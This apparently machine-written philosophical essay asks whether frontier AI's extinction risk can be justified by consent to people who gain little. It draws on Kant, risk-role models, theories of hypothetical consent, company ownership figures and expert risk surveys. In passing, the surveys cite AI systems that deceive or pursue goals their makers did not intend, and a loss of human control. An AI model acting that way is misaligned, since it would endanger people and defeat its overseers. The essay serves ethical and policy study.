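# When a Few Profit from Frontier AI and Everyone Bears Its Catastrophic Risk

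## The objection that everyone is exposed while few gain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, think it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. If the work goes well, the gains go largely to the companies' owners, their home states and early users, but extinction would kill everyone, including people who never used an AI system. One moral objection to this mismatch, which draws on Immanuel Kant, is that the people who stand to gain are gambling with the lives of others who have not consented and may have little reason to.

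Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrated the objection with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They assumed that superintelligence, meaning general AI that far outstrips human cognitive ability, will arrive this century. Creating it would carry some risk to humanity's existence, and the girl would bear her share of that risk whether or not she took part in the project or agreed to it. They concluded that fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

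Bostrom and his co-authors asked in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should push a policymaker, whatever views the policymaker starts from, without defending any one moral theory. They concluded that anyone who gives weight to fairness has a reason to want compensation or benefit-sharing for the people exposed, and they generalised this idea into a Risk Compensation Principle. The principle covers what the girl should get if the project goes ahead, but a Kantian can use her case to ask whether anyone may go ahead with it at all.

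### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson built a model of risk that distinguishes three roles: the decision-maker, the beneficiary, and the person exposed. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, calls the roles "distinct but compatible", so one person may hold two or all three.

A patient who chooses surgery may die on the operating table, hopes to live longer, and makes the choice himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement gives a single non-expert a veto in medicine. The surgeon earns a fee and runs no risk of dying, and people mostly accept this because the patient can say no. In frontier AI, the risk, the benefit, and the decision are spread among different people.

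| | Decides | Gains | Risks death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who chooses surgery | yes | yes | yes |
| Surgeon | in part, since she can decline to operate | yes | no |
| Head of a frontier AI company | yes | yes | yes |
| Paying user of AI | no | yes | yes |
| The girl in Azerbaijan | no | uncertain, perhaps nothing | yes |

The third row is unusual, because philosophers who use this kind of map to criticise a technology often find that the people in charge have shielded themselves. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) applies such a map to rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain and then record the results on it. The paper identifies two troubling combinations: operators who decide and profit without bearing comparable risk, and users who bear the risk with no say and no adequate protection. In 111 of the 129 projects examined,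 operators could change the underlying contracts immediately, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first.

The girl is like those users, except that she never deposited anything and cannot escape the risk. The head of the AI company is not much like the operators, at least where extinction is concerned, because he would die too. For lesser harms, the usual gap in exposure returns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 24 AI risks involving 272 experts, participants rated users and affected members of the public as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They mostly rated the firms that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable.

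Developers risk their own lives along with everyone else's, so the complaint about extinction risk cannot be that they risk only other people's. Sharing the risk gives them a motive for caution, which counts for something. But a developer who accepts the risk does so with his own gains in view, and he imposes the same risk on the girl, who has much less to gain, if anything.

Hermansson and Hansson attached seven questions to their model, and Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) go through them one at a time in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. Several are easy to answer in the girl's case. She had no part in the decision, and she lacks the relevant information because she has never heard of AI. There are also people whom nobody could inform or include, such as small children. How far she benefits from the exposure is unclear. Whether the decision-makers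 benefit from it depends on how one reads the question, because they profit from the activity that endangers her but gain nothing from the danger itself.

The remaining questions are whether the distribution is fair and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. The model deliberately leaves these open because Hermansson and Hansson held that what counts as fair depends on one's moral theory. It identifies which roles to examine, but judging whether the distribution is fair requires a moral theory as well.

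### Kant's formula and three kinds of consent

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. One of them, the formula of humanity, requires us to treat people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Hiring a plumber uses him as a means, but not merely as a means, since he agrees to the job and has his own purposes in taking it. Kant argued that a man who borrows money on a promise he intends to break does violate the formula, because the lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him.

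The girl's case fits this less neatly than the lender's. AI companies do not use her for anything. Their plans would work just as well if she did not exist, and the danger to her is a by-product. The objection therefore relies on the other half of the formula, which requires us to treat people as ends, and takes it to mean that anyone who puts a person's life at risk must justify doing so to that person. A Kantian could dispute this reading of Kant.

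The argument involves three kinds of consent. Actual consent is agreement a person has given, such as by signing a hospital form. Possible consent, a weaker idea from Kant, requires that the people under an arrangement could agree to it, whether or not they have. Hypothetical consent is agreement a person would give under stated conditions, such as being well informed and thinking clearly, although nobody has asked her. Philosophers disagree about how much hypothetical consent can justify.

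### The argument and its disputed premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Exposing someone to a risk of death needs a justification she could accept.
2. Nearly everyone exposed to the catastrophic risk from frontier AI has given no actual consent to it.
3. So a consent-based justification must rest on hypothetical consent.
4. Hypothetical consent requires that each person have sufficient reason to agree.
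5. Under the mismatch, many people lack such reason.

If all this is right, consent cannot justify the development of frontier AI to those people. The word "each" in premise 4 makes the argument so demanding, because it is not enough for most people, or people on average, to have sufficient reason.

Utilitarians reject premise 1, because they think a justification depends on the total good and harm and need not satisfy any particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk illustrates this with a case in which we must expose either one person to a 0.9 chance of death or a hundred people to a 0.01 chance each. Maximising expected utility favours the first option, since 0.9 expected deaths are fewer than 1, even though it concentrates the danger on one person. By the same reasoning, large enough gains for others could outweigh the risk to the girl even if she got nothing.

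The same disagreement exists in nuclear policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fourth safety principle requires activities that create radiation risks to "yield an overall benefit". Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand think this leaves out who benefits, and rewrite the principle to require that the benefit reach the people near the plant. Premise 1 reflects their view.

Even someone sympathetic to premise 1 has to qualify it. Driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident dies, and a strict right against every such increase would make social life impossible. According to the encyclopedia entry, other considerations can therefore override the right not to bear risks from others, but nobody has a convincing rule for when they do. A simple probability threshold looks arbitrary. Robert Nozick pointed out that the rights tradition sets no minimum size for a theft, since stealing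 even a penny violates a right. An exception for tiny risks would cover frontier AI only if its risk of causing extinction is tiny, and estimates of that risk differ enormously.

Premise 2, that almost nobody exposed has actually consented, is the hardest of the five to deny. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an angry 2026 opinion piece, argues at length against the companies. Its best evidence is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that the company was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, because if he were an outsider, he would wonder why these people "get to decide what happens to me". According to the piece, OpenAI never did this.

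The piece also claims, on weaker evidence, that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise. It cites a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. Being concerned about AI in daily life is different from voting to stop frontier development, and the survey did not cover people in other countries, such as Azerbaijan. But premise 2 requires only that people have not agreed, not that they are hostile, and people who have said nothing have not agreed.

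Two replies to this objection are that hundreds of millions of people use AI products and that elected governments allow companies to build them. Using a chatbot is a poor sign of consent to extinction risk, because a person who refuses to use one faces the same risk. The reply about governments is stronger for citizens of the states where the companies work, but it is weak for the girl, who has no vote in those states.

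Requiring everyone's actual consent before the project goes ahead would rule out too much. According to the encyclopedia entry, such a rule would let any resident veto anyone else's driving, and people would block one another into a stalemate. A patient can hold a veto because the operation is on his body alone. With billions of people exposed, somebody will always refuse, perhaps for a bad reason, and a defender of AI can fairly say that no large undertaking could pass the test. This is why premise 3 moves to hypothetical consent.

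The move leaves out possible consent. This is a weaker requirement than hypothetical consent, because a person may be able to agree to an arrangement that she would not agree to. A defender of frontier AI who gives up on hypothetical consent might still appeal to this weaker test, which is Kant's own. Whether the mismatch passes it is a separate question from premises 4 and 5.

Premise 4 assumes that each person makes the imagined agreement knowing her own place in the world. Contract theorists have often instead imagined people choosing a social order before they know which position in it they will hold. John Rawls thought they would pick the order whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of ending up as anybody, and had them pick the order with the highest expected utility. On Harsanyi's version the mismatch nearly disappears, because a chooser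 who might turn out to be a shareholder counts the shareholder's gains as partly her own. The encyclopedia entry is sceptical that such devices help with actual risks, because real people are not ignorant in this way about who they are. That seems right for the girl, who complains that she does have a particular place and that it is a bad one from which to enter this gamble.

Most of the remaining dispute is about premise 5, and it depends on what counts as a sufficient reason. If only a person's own expected gains count, the answer depends on what frontier AI might bring her and on the baseline, the alternative we compare it with. Her gains could be large. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could lead fairly quickly to technology that frees human life from ageing, so people who care about their own survival might have a strong interest in its arriving in time for them.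 Someone old or gravely ill could then have sufficient reason to run a risk that a healthy child does not, provided the treatment would reach them. If other kinds of reasons also count, such as concern for one's children or for humanity, a person might have sufficient reason to agree without expecting much for herself. Such reasons can also count against agreeing, since a person may care about what everyone else would lose through extinction.

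Some critics of the race to superintelligence object to how the gains would be divided, and would take a different view if that changed. One recent writer signed the public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The writer signed because they expect everyone to share the risks while the benefits stay in the United States, China or both. If superintelligence were to benefit all humanity, they might accept some risk for the sake of its potential, which includes help against other threats to human survival.

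The same writer agrees that the main danger is losing control of the system, but adds a second that arises only if the developers keep control. The leading states might then stop every other country from building superintelligence, by force if necessary, and hold a lasting monopoly on invention. On that forecast, the girl would bear a risk of death from AI and could end up worse off than she would have been without it, even if the developers keep control.

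## Who gains from frontier AI and who is exposed to its risks

Whether people like the girl in Azerbaijan have sufficient reason to accept the risk depends partly on how much frontier AI benefits them and how likely it is to cause extinction. If it already made nearly everyone much better off, premise 5 would be hard to defend. If the chance of extinction were close to zero, disagreement over how the gains are divided would be an ordinary dispute about inequality.

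### Who owns the leading developers

The best evidence about ownership concerns Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because it had to publish its accounts before listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) summarised the revenue, losses and voting rules in its filing, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* covered the largest corporate stakes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Its *Our structure* shows how its shares were divided in October 2025, but most newer figures come from people who described confidential investor briefings to journalists, as in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

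| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in a private funding round |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same months | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Largest known owners | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, the seven founders about 10% | Microsoft about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025) |
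| Control | the founders have 50.1% of the votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | the Foundation appoints the whole board |

Valuations reflect the profits investors expect in the future, and they can change quickly. OpenAI hoped for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that neither company made an operating profit between July and September, and that OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue. So the owners' gains so far are mostly shares that others will buy at a high price.

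The revenue comparison is rough because the two companies calculate revenue differently. Even for OpenAI alone, one report put annualised revenue at the end of September at about $50 billion and another at $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. OpenAI's ownership percentages are also out of date, because new shares dilute existing stakes. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, of which Amazon promised $50 billion, some of it conditional, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*.

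The largest personal fortunes belong to founders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported a calculation that the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or more than $20 billion each on average. They also sold over 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion. Although the founders own a tenth of the company, one special share gives them a majority of the votes. Amazon and Google together own far more, but their shares carry no votes. In the terms of Hermansson and Hansson's model, the founders both decide and benefit, while Amazon and Google benefit without a formal say. The two companies can still influence Anthropic because it depends on them for computing power and for access to many of its customers.

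Anthropic's employees have also become rich. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*, cited data from Hill, a platform that tracks shares in private companies. According to Hill, about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in shares at the offer price, and about 600 held more than $100 million. Most of them cannot sell all their shares for months, so some of this wealth could still disappear. SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires when it listed in June, though only some of them work on AI.

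Ordinary savers own shares in the companies too, but their stakes appear to be small. Someone with a pension that tracks a stock index may soon own a small part of Anthropic without knowing it. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* reported that Anthropic aimed to sell 15–20% of the offering to small investors. But the offering covered only about 7% of the company's value, before counting stock options and similar rights. If Anthropic met its target, small investors received between 1.1% and 1.5% of the company, and on Intropic's estimate index funds would own at most a little over 2%. In OpenAI's March round, individual investors supplied about $3 billion, or 2.5% of the money.

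Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft are public companies with millions of shareholders, so their stakes in AI developers spread the gains to people with savings in the stock market. Investors also come from more countries than the developers do. A group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round, and the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February. In October DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was close to raising $12 billion. For someone in a village in Azerbaijan, it makes little difference whether the shareholders are in San Francisco, Abu Dhabi or Hangzhou.

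The OpenAI Foundation is the most interesting exception, because it is a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It owns shares in OpenAI and has a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says this positions the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that it gave out about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation took its present form only in October 2025 and a charity cannot easily spend shares in a private company. Even so, nearly all of the benefit to humanity from this stake is still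 only promised, and the girl has no enforceable claim to it.

### Gains that reach people who own nothing

Most people who use frontier AI do not pay for it. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. This implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive, of whom more than a billion pay nothing. Most beneficiaries of frontier AI are therefore neither owners nor paying customers, which is the best evidence against the claim that only a few people gain.

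Investors currently cover part of the cost of what these users receive. OpenAI lost about $1.09 for every dollar it earned between July and September, on its own adjusted measure. Only part of that loss subsidizes present users, because some of the money goes into building future models. OpenAI also began showing advertisements on ChatGPT this year to earn more from its users. Competition has lowered prices too. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026 while trying to catch up with Anthropic, and in October it released a model for routine office work at half the price of two others in its range. If this competition continues, customers could end up with much of the value and owners with less than today's share prices imply. If one company pulls far ahead, it will have less reason to cut prices.

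The number of users shows how widely the technology is used but is a poor measure of how much each person gains. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe or may depend on the system for her job. People can stop using a free product at any time, so those who return presumably find it worth their time. Because a free product adds nothing to sales figures, measuring its value to them would require finding out how much money they would accept to give it up. That amount would also vary with income, since a poor person might accept a small sum for something she values highly.

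Sales figures suggest that the gains are very unequal between countries. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. But sales are an imperfect guide to who benefits. About $3.8 billion of the company's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and $789 million came from subscriptions. An American firm that pays to build software with Claude may sell that software in Nigeria or Pakistan. People in poor countries are also more likely to rely on free products, which don't appear in sales figures. Still, most high-value commercial use takes place in rich economies. Even a free chatbot requires a phone, a connection and a system that works well in the user's language.

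Medicine could reach her without any of these. A cheap vaccine or drug developed with the help of AI would benefit people who have never seen a chatbot, and for many of the world's poor it would matter far more than an office assistant. Developers hope for gains on this scale. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus described a vision to "bring forth an age of miracles". A company writes a prospectus to sell shares, so this is weak evidence that such gains will come, and even weaker evidence that poor countries will be able to afford them. The treatments against ageing that Bostrom and colleagues had in mind do not exist yet. An estimate of what such medicine is worth to the girl therefore has to combine the chance that AI produces it with her access, meaning the probability that she receives the main benefits if AI development succeeds.

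### People who may lose even if the technology works

So far, the worst case considered for the girl has been that she gains nothing. But some people could end up worse off even if AI causes no disaster and does what its developers want. Workers whose jobs it takes over are the obvious example, and they may live in the same countries as the shareholders.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides the most detailed recent evidence on what experts expect. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. It ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause by 2030.

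The study's top level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. This is a far lower bar than extinction or a disaster of similar scale, so it helps to call this level "large-scale harm" to distinguish it from them. A financial loss equal to the $107.3 billion that Anthropic alone raised in its listing and the accompanying private share sale would have met the definition.

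One of the 24 risks combined the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing large-scale harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices, and an 11% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. Its mean severity was 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, just below the highest score for any risk, 3.49. When the researchers asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

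These results are hard to interpret because the category combines concern about concentrated power with concern about unequal gains. An expert who feared that a government would use AI to hold on to power would have scored it high even without caring who got rich. The study therefore shows that many specialists consider the concentration of AI's power and benefits dangerous, but not how many object to unequal gains as such. One participant connected the two concerns, saying that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position and makes the pattern difficult to reverse.

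The experts judged inequality and unemployment separately, and gave them an 11% chance of causing large-scale harm even with practical countermeasures. One expert expected AI to destroy jobs in some sectors while enriching the people who own and control it. The study also describes an argument that losing a job to AI might be worse than an ordinary layoff. Governments and employers have had to treat people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. If AI can replace that work, strikes lose their force, and people could lose some political influence along with their wages. This is a forecast, and cheaper goods might leave some displaced workers better off overall. But workers who expect to lose both income and influence have less reason to accept the risk than people who expect nothing to change.

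The wealth from frontier AI can also hurt people nearby by making housing less affordable. The average home in San Francisco, where most of Anthropic's staff work, sold for about $1.7 million in October, around 19% more than a year earlier, according to Redfin figures cited by TRT Haber. The national median stayed almost flat at $416,700. San Francisco prices rose before Anthropic's employees could sell any shares on the stock exchange, so the listing cannot explain the whole increase. But nurses and others hoping to buy a home in the city now compete with several thousand new millionaires.

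### How likely experts think extinction is

The Delphi study cites an estimate of roughly 3% for the probability that AI causes human extinction this century. The estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise with results published in 2023; the study did not ask its own participants for one. The forecasters gave their answers before any of the systems now on sale existed. Research on long-range forecasting, including that tournament, has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. People who trust a good record more than subject knowledge should therefore expect a figure below 3%.

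Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how researchers word the question and define a disaster. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 800 million people by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Over nearly the same period, the Delphi experts put the chance of large-scale harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, at 21.5%. For AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, they put it at about 17%, or 9% with practical countermeasures. The Delphi threshold for deaths was 800 times lower than the tournaments' threshold, and large financial losses could also count, so the two sets of figures can both be right.

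The Delphi percentages are averages of personal judgements, and the sample may overrepresent people who worry about AI. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered in response to a public call. People who fear AI are probably more willing to complete a survey about its dangers. Experts also rated severity only in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. The sample is also a weak guide to who bears the risk, because 79% of the participants came from Europe or North America, while most of the people the objector is concerned about live elsewhere.

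The heads of the companies speak of the danger in similar terms. Sam Altman told *Fortune* in September 2026 that even a fairly low chance of extinction from AI was unacceptable, as ynet's *סם אלטמן* reported. He mentioned 10, 8 and 6 percent only to say that the exact number did not change the responsibility, and he doubted that anyone could calculate it precisely. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if developers do not act responsibly. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how probable these risks are. Unlike the girl, investors received a written warning of these risks and could decide whether to buy, although declining the shares would not protect them.

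All of these estimates are uncertain, but even if the 3% figure were ten times too high, the risk would be too large to qualify for an exemption for tiny risks. The chance would still be about 1 in 330 over the century, far greater than the danger a resident accepts from any one stranger driving through her town. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million could still claim the exemption, but would have to explain why both the specialists and the developers are so far off.

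### Who would be hurt in a disaster short of extinction

Share prices give little information about how likely human extinction is, because extinction would kill shareholders too. An investor who foresaw it and sold beforehand would not survive to spend the money, so investors can reasonably ignore extinction when valuing shares.

People are equally exposed to a catastrophe only if it kills everyone. People with good hospitals and the means to isolate themselves would be more likely to survive a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, and a financial collapse would hurt people with savings differently from people who live on each day's earnings. The Delphi experts also rated some groups as more vulnerable than others. They usually rated developers of general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, damage to their reputations and new regulation. They rated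 users and the public, who face the harms themselves, as more vulnerable still. For the concentration of power, the experts agreed that users were extremely vulnerable.

The group the experts rated least vulnerable, firms that supply computing power and data, overlaps with the owners. Amazon and Google rent out much of the computing power that AI runs on, and together they own 28.4% of Anthropic. The experts did not rate these two companies by name, and their category also included firms that only sell data. If the ratings hold for Amazon and Google, two of the companies that gain most from frontier AI are also among the least vulnerable to harms short of extinction.

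The experts gave developers and governments the main responsibility for preventing harm and gave the public little, since it has almost no power to do so. The study compares this to what economists call moral hazard, where people take more risk because others bear part of the loss. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the full burden of the delay, while everyone enjoys the added safety. Developers' fear for their own lives does little to prevent disasters that would mostly harm other people, and those disasters could be the more likely kind.

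The claim that everyone is exposed is therefore correct for extinction, but it understates the unfairness of smaller disasters, because the people with the least to gain also have the least protection. The claim that few people gain is true of great wealth, which has gone mostly to a few thousand founders and employees and a small number of large investors. It is false if gains include the benefits of using AI, since more than a billion people already get something from it for free, though nobody can say with confidence how much it is worth to them. The objection doesn't depend on this claim, because Premise 4 requires sufficient reason for each person, and billions of people have neither shares nor regular access to the technology. Whether they have sufficient reason depends almost entirely on gains that have not yet arrived.

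## What hypothetical consent is and when it can justify a risk

An unconscious woman arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion, and she cannot give it. The surgeon goes ahead because she would have agreed if she had been awake, and most people think the surgeon acts rightly. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) begins with this case, a common one in the philosophy of consent. A defender of frontier AI might hope that the same kind of hypothetical agreement can also justify putting strangers' lives at risk.

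The case is persuasive for three reasons. The woman would die before anyone could ask her, the transfusion is for her benefit, and it fits her values as far as anyone can tell, because most people want to go on living. If she were going to wake in ten minutes and could safely wait, the surgeon ought to ask her first.

### Checking the patient's case against frontier AI

Most people exposed to the risk from frontier AI are conscious and can be asked whether they accept it. Pollsters can question a sample of adults within days, and OpenAI could put a question to the nearly 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Nobody can ask babies, people in comas or people not yet born. The girl in Azerbaijan has never heard of artificial intelligence, but that is a reason to explain it to her or her parents rather than guess what they would say.

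A developer might reply that there is no time to ask people for their consent. Enoch describes a case where this is true, in which someone physically holds back a stranger about to step onto an unstable bridge because they share no language and an interpreter would come too late. But that stranger is already in danger, and the person holding him back is trying to get him out of it. AI companies are in a hurry largely because of one another. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes how OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and how Anthropic and xAI later grew out of distrust of OpenAI. The comparison with the bridge holds only if a more reckless company is about to build the same system and getting there first makes the public safer. Some people at the companies believe this. Even so, the race has gone on for years, so the companies have had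 time to ask the public.

The transfusion also removes a danger that the surgeon did not create, and the woman herself benefits, whereas frontier AI adds a danger and most of its gains so far have gone to a few people. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who gives the unconscious woman an experimental drug that might kill her, because the results will enrich the hospital's owners and may help some patients years later. Few people would accept that surgeon's claim that she would have agreed. The comparison is unfair to frontier AI in one respect, because some of the people at risk could gain a great deal themselves. For a dying man who would receive the treatments that AI might produce, the gamble looks much more like the transfusion. The transfusion is therefore a better model for some people than for others, depending largely on how the gains are divided.

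The surgeon's guess about the woman's values is a safe one, and she can correct it. If she finds a card in the woman's wallet refusing blood, she can withhold it and still give blood to the next patient. Developers cannot expose only the people who would agree to an extinction risk and spare everyone else, so a single decision has to fit the values of about eight billion people.

### Dworkin's objection

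Some philosophers think that hypothetical consent cannot justify anything, even in the surgeon's case. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this objection in 1975, against Rawls's theory of justice. He held that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark 2000) quotes his objection and illustrates it with a man who weeds your garden without asking and then demands $25 on the grounds that you would have agreed to that price. Even if you would have agreed, you don't owe him the money.

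Dworkin added that if you would have agreed to something, you presumably had reasons, and those reasons may justify it on their own. Enoch applies this to the unconscious patient, whose transfusion is supposed to be permissible because she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. But then those facts make the transfusion permissible, and her imagined agreement is just another consequence of them.

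Suppose a developer claims that the girl would accept the risk because AI may cure a disease that would otherwise kill her. On Dworkin's view, the possible cure is the whole argument, so the developer should show that it is likely and that it will reach her. The same objection applies to critics of the companies. "She would never have agreed" adds nothing to "this is a bad deal for her", so a critic who accepts Dworkin's point has to explain directly what is wrong with the deal. The critic could still point to the unequal division of gains, but as an unfairness and not as evidence of what she would have agreed to.

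### What imagined agreement can still show

Stark concedes that hypothetical consent binds nobody, but argues that it was never meant to. The prohibition on torture applies even to people who have not agreed to it, so most moral principles must get their authority from something other than actual consent. Contract theorists suggest that a principle is justified if idealised people, who are rational and well informed, would choose it. In some theories, these people also want terms that others can accept. Their choice shows that each real person has a reason to follow the principle.

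According to Stark, a principle is just in Rawls's theory because the idealised people would choose it, much as the result of a fair procedure is fair whatever it turns out to be. Stark says critics often assume the reverse, that these people would choose the principle because it is just, which would make their choice redundant. Stark's reading answers Dworkin only if we can describe the idealised people without first deciding what is fair. I doubt that everyone would describe them in the same way. A shareholder and a villager, for example, might disagree about which facts the idealised people should ignore.

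Stark also argues that showing someone has reason to accept a principle does not entitle anyone to force it on her. A patient may have every reason to have an operation, but if doctors operate against her will, she has not had it voluntarily. Stark was writing about moral rules and laws, and exposing the girl to a risk is not quite coercion, since nobody makes her do anything. But she has no more chance to decline than the patient does. At best, a developer could show that she has reason to accept a principle that allows companies to build frontier AI. The developer would need a further argument to show that companies may go ahead without asking her.

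Enoch defends hypothetical consent by comparing two other unconscious patients, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions and a man who is terrified of needles. Both would have refused a transfusion if awake, and it would help them equally. Enoch thinks the surgeon may treat the frightened patient, and that treating the believer is at least more troubling. The believer's refusal comes from a commitment that is part of who she is, while the frightened patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. On this view, hypothetical consent matters as a way of respecting a person's deepest commitments.

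This gives Enoch an answer to the charge that imagined agreement adds no justification of its own. The unconscious woman might want to live out of fear of death, for the sake of her family, or to finish a philosophy paper. The surgeon doesn't need to know which, only that she would agree. Enoch admits that this answer works less well when we imagine the person as rational, because asking what she would rationally accept may already be asking what good reasons there are. So the answer works better for a claim about what the girl would accept if she knew the facts than for a claim about what she would accept if she were fully rational.

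Even where hypothetical consent works, Enoch thinks it answers only one of two concerns about autonomy. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but he should have the last word on his own dinner. He calls this concern sovereignty, and argues that what a person would have decided is irrelevant to it. A dictator whose rule happened to suit everyone's deepest commitments would still violate their sovereignty. Enoch therefore calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

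Altman remarked in 2016 that an outsider would wonder why these people get to decide what happens to him. This is a concern about sovereignty, and dividing the gains equally would not answer it, because the girl could receive a full share and still have had no say. Enoch does allow that it counts in an arrangement's favour if it fits everyone's deep commitments, so a fairer division could strengthen the case for frontier AI among people who care about fairness.

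### Four meanings of "she would agree"

People who appeal to hypothetical consent can mean quite different things by it, and the division of gains matters differently in each.

| Version | The question it raises about the girl |
|---|---|
| What she would in fact say | If someone explained the risk and asked her, would she say yes? |
| What her self-interest recommends | Does she stand to gain more than she risks losing? |
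| What she could not reasonably reject | Would it be unreasonable of her to reject a principle that allows the project? |
| What a whole people could possibly agree to | Could a people that includes her agree to this arrangement at all? |

If the question is what she would say, the gains matter as much as she thinks they do. She might accept the risk for a small gift from a persuasive visitor, or refuse a fortune because she dislikes strangers getting rich by endangering her. Her answer also need not reflect her deepest commitments. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who, if awake and facing death, would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch is unsure how a surgeon should treat this man while he is unconscious.

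A self-interested person cares about other people's fortunes only if they make her worse off, so the unequal division matters to her mainly because it may leave her with too little to make the risk worthwhile. Stark compares contract theories of this kind to a shopkeeper who, to stay in business, sells a product she objects to. The shopkeeper has a reason to go along with the arrangement but doesn't accept it for its own sake. A country that welcomed frontier AI only because it feared falling behind its rivals would be in a similar position.

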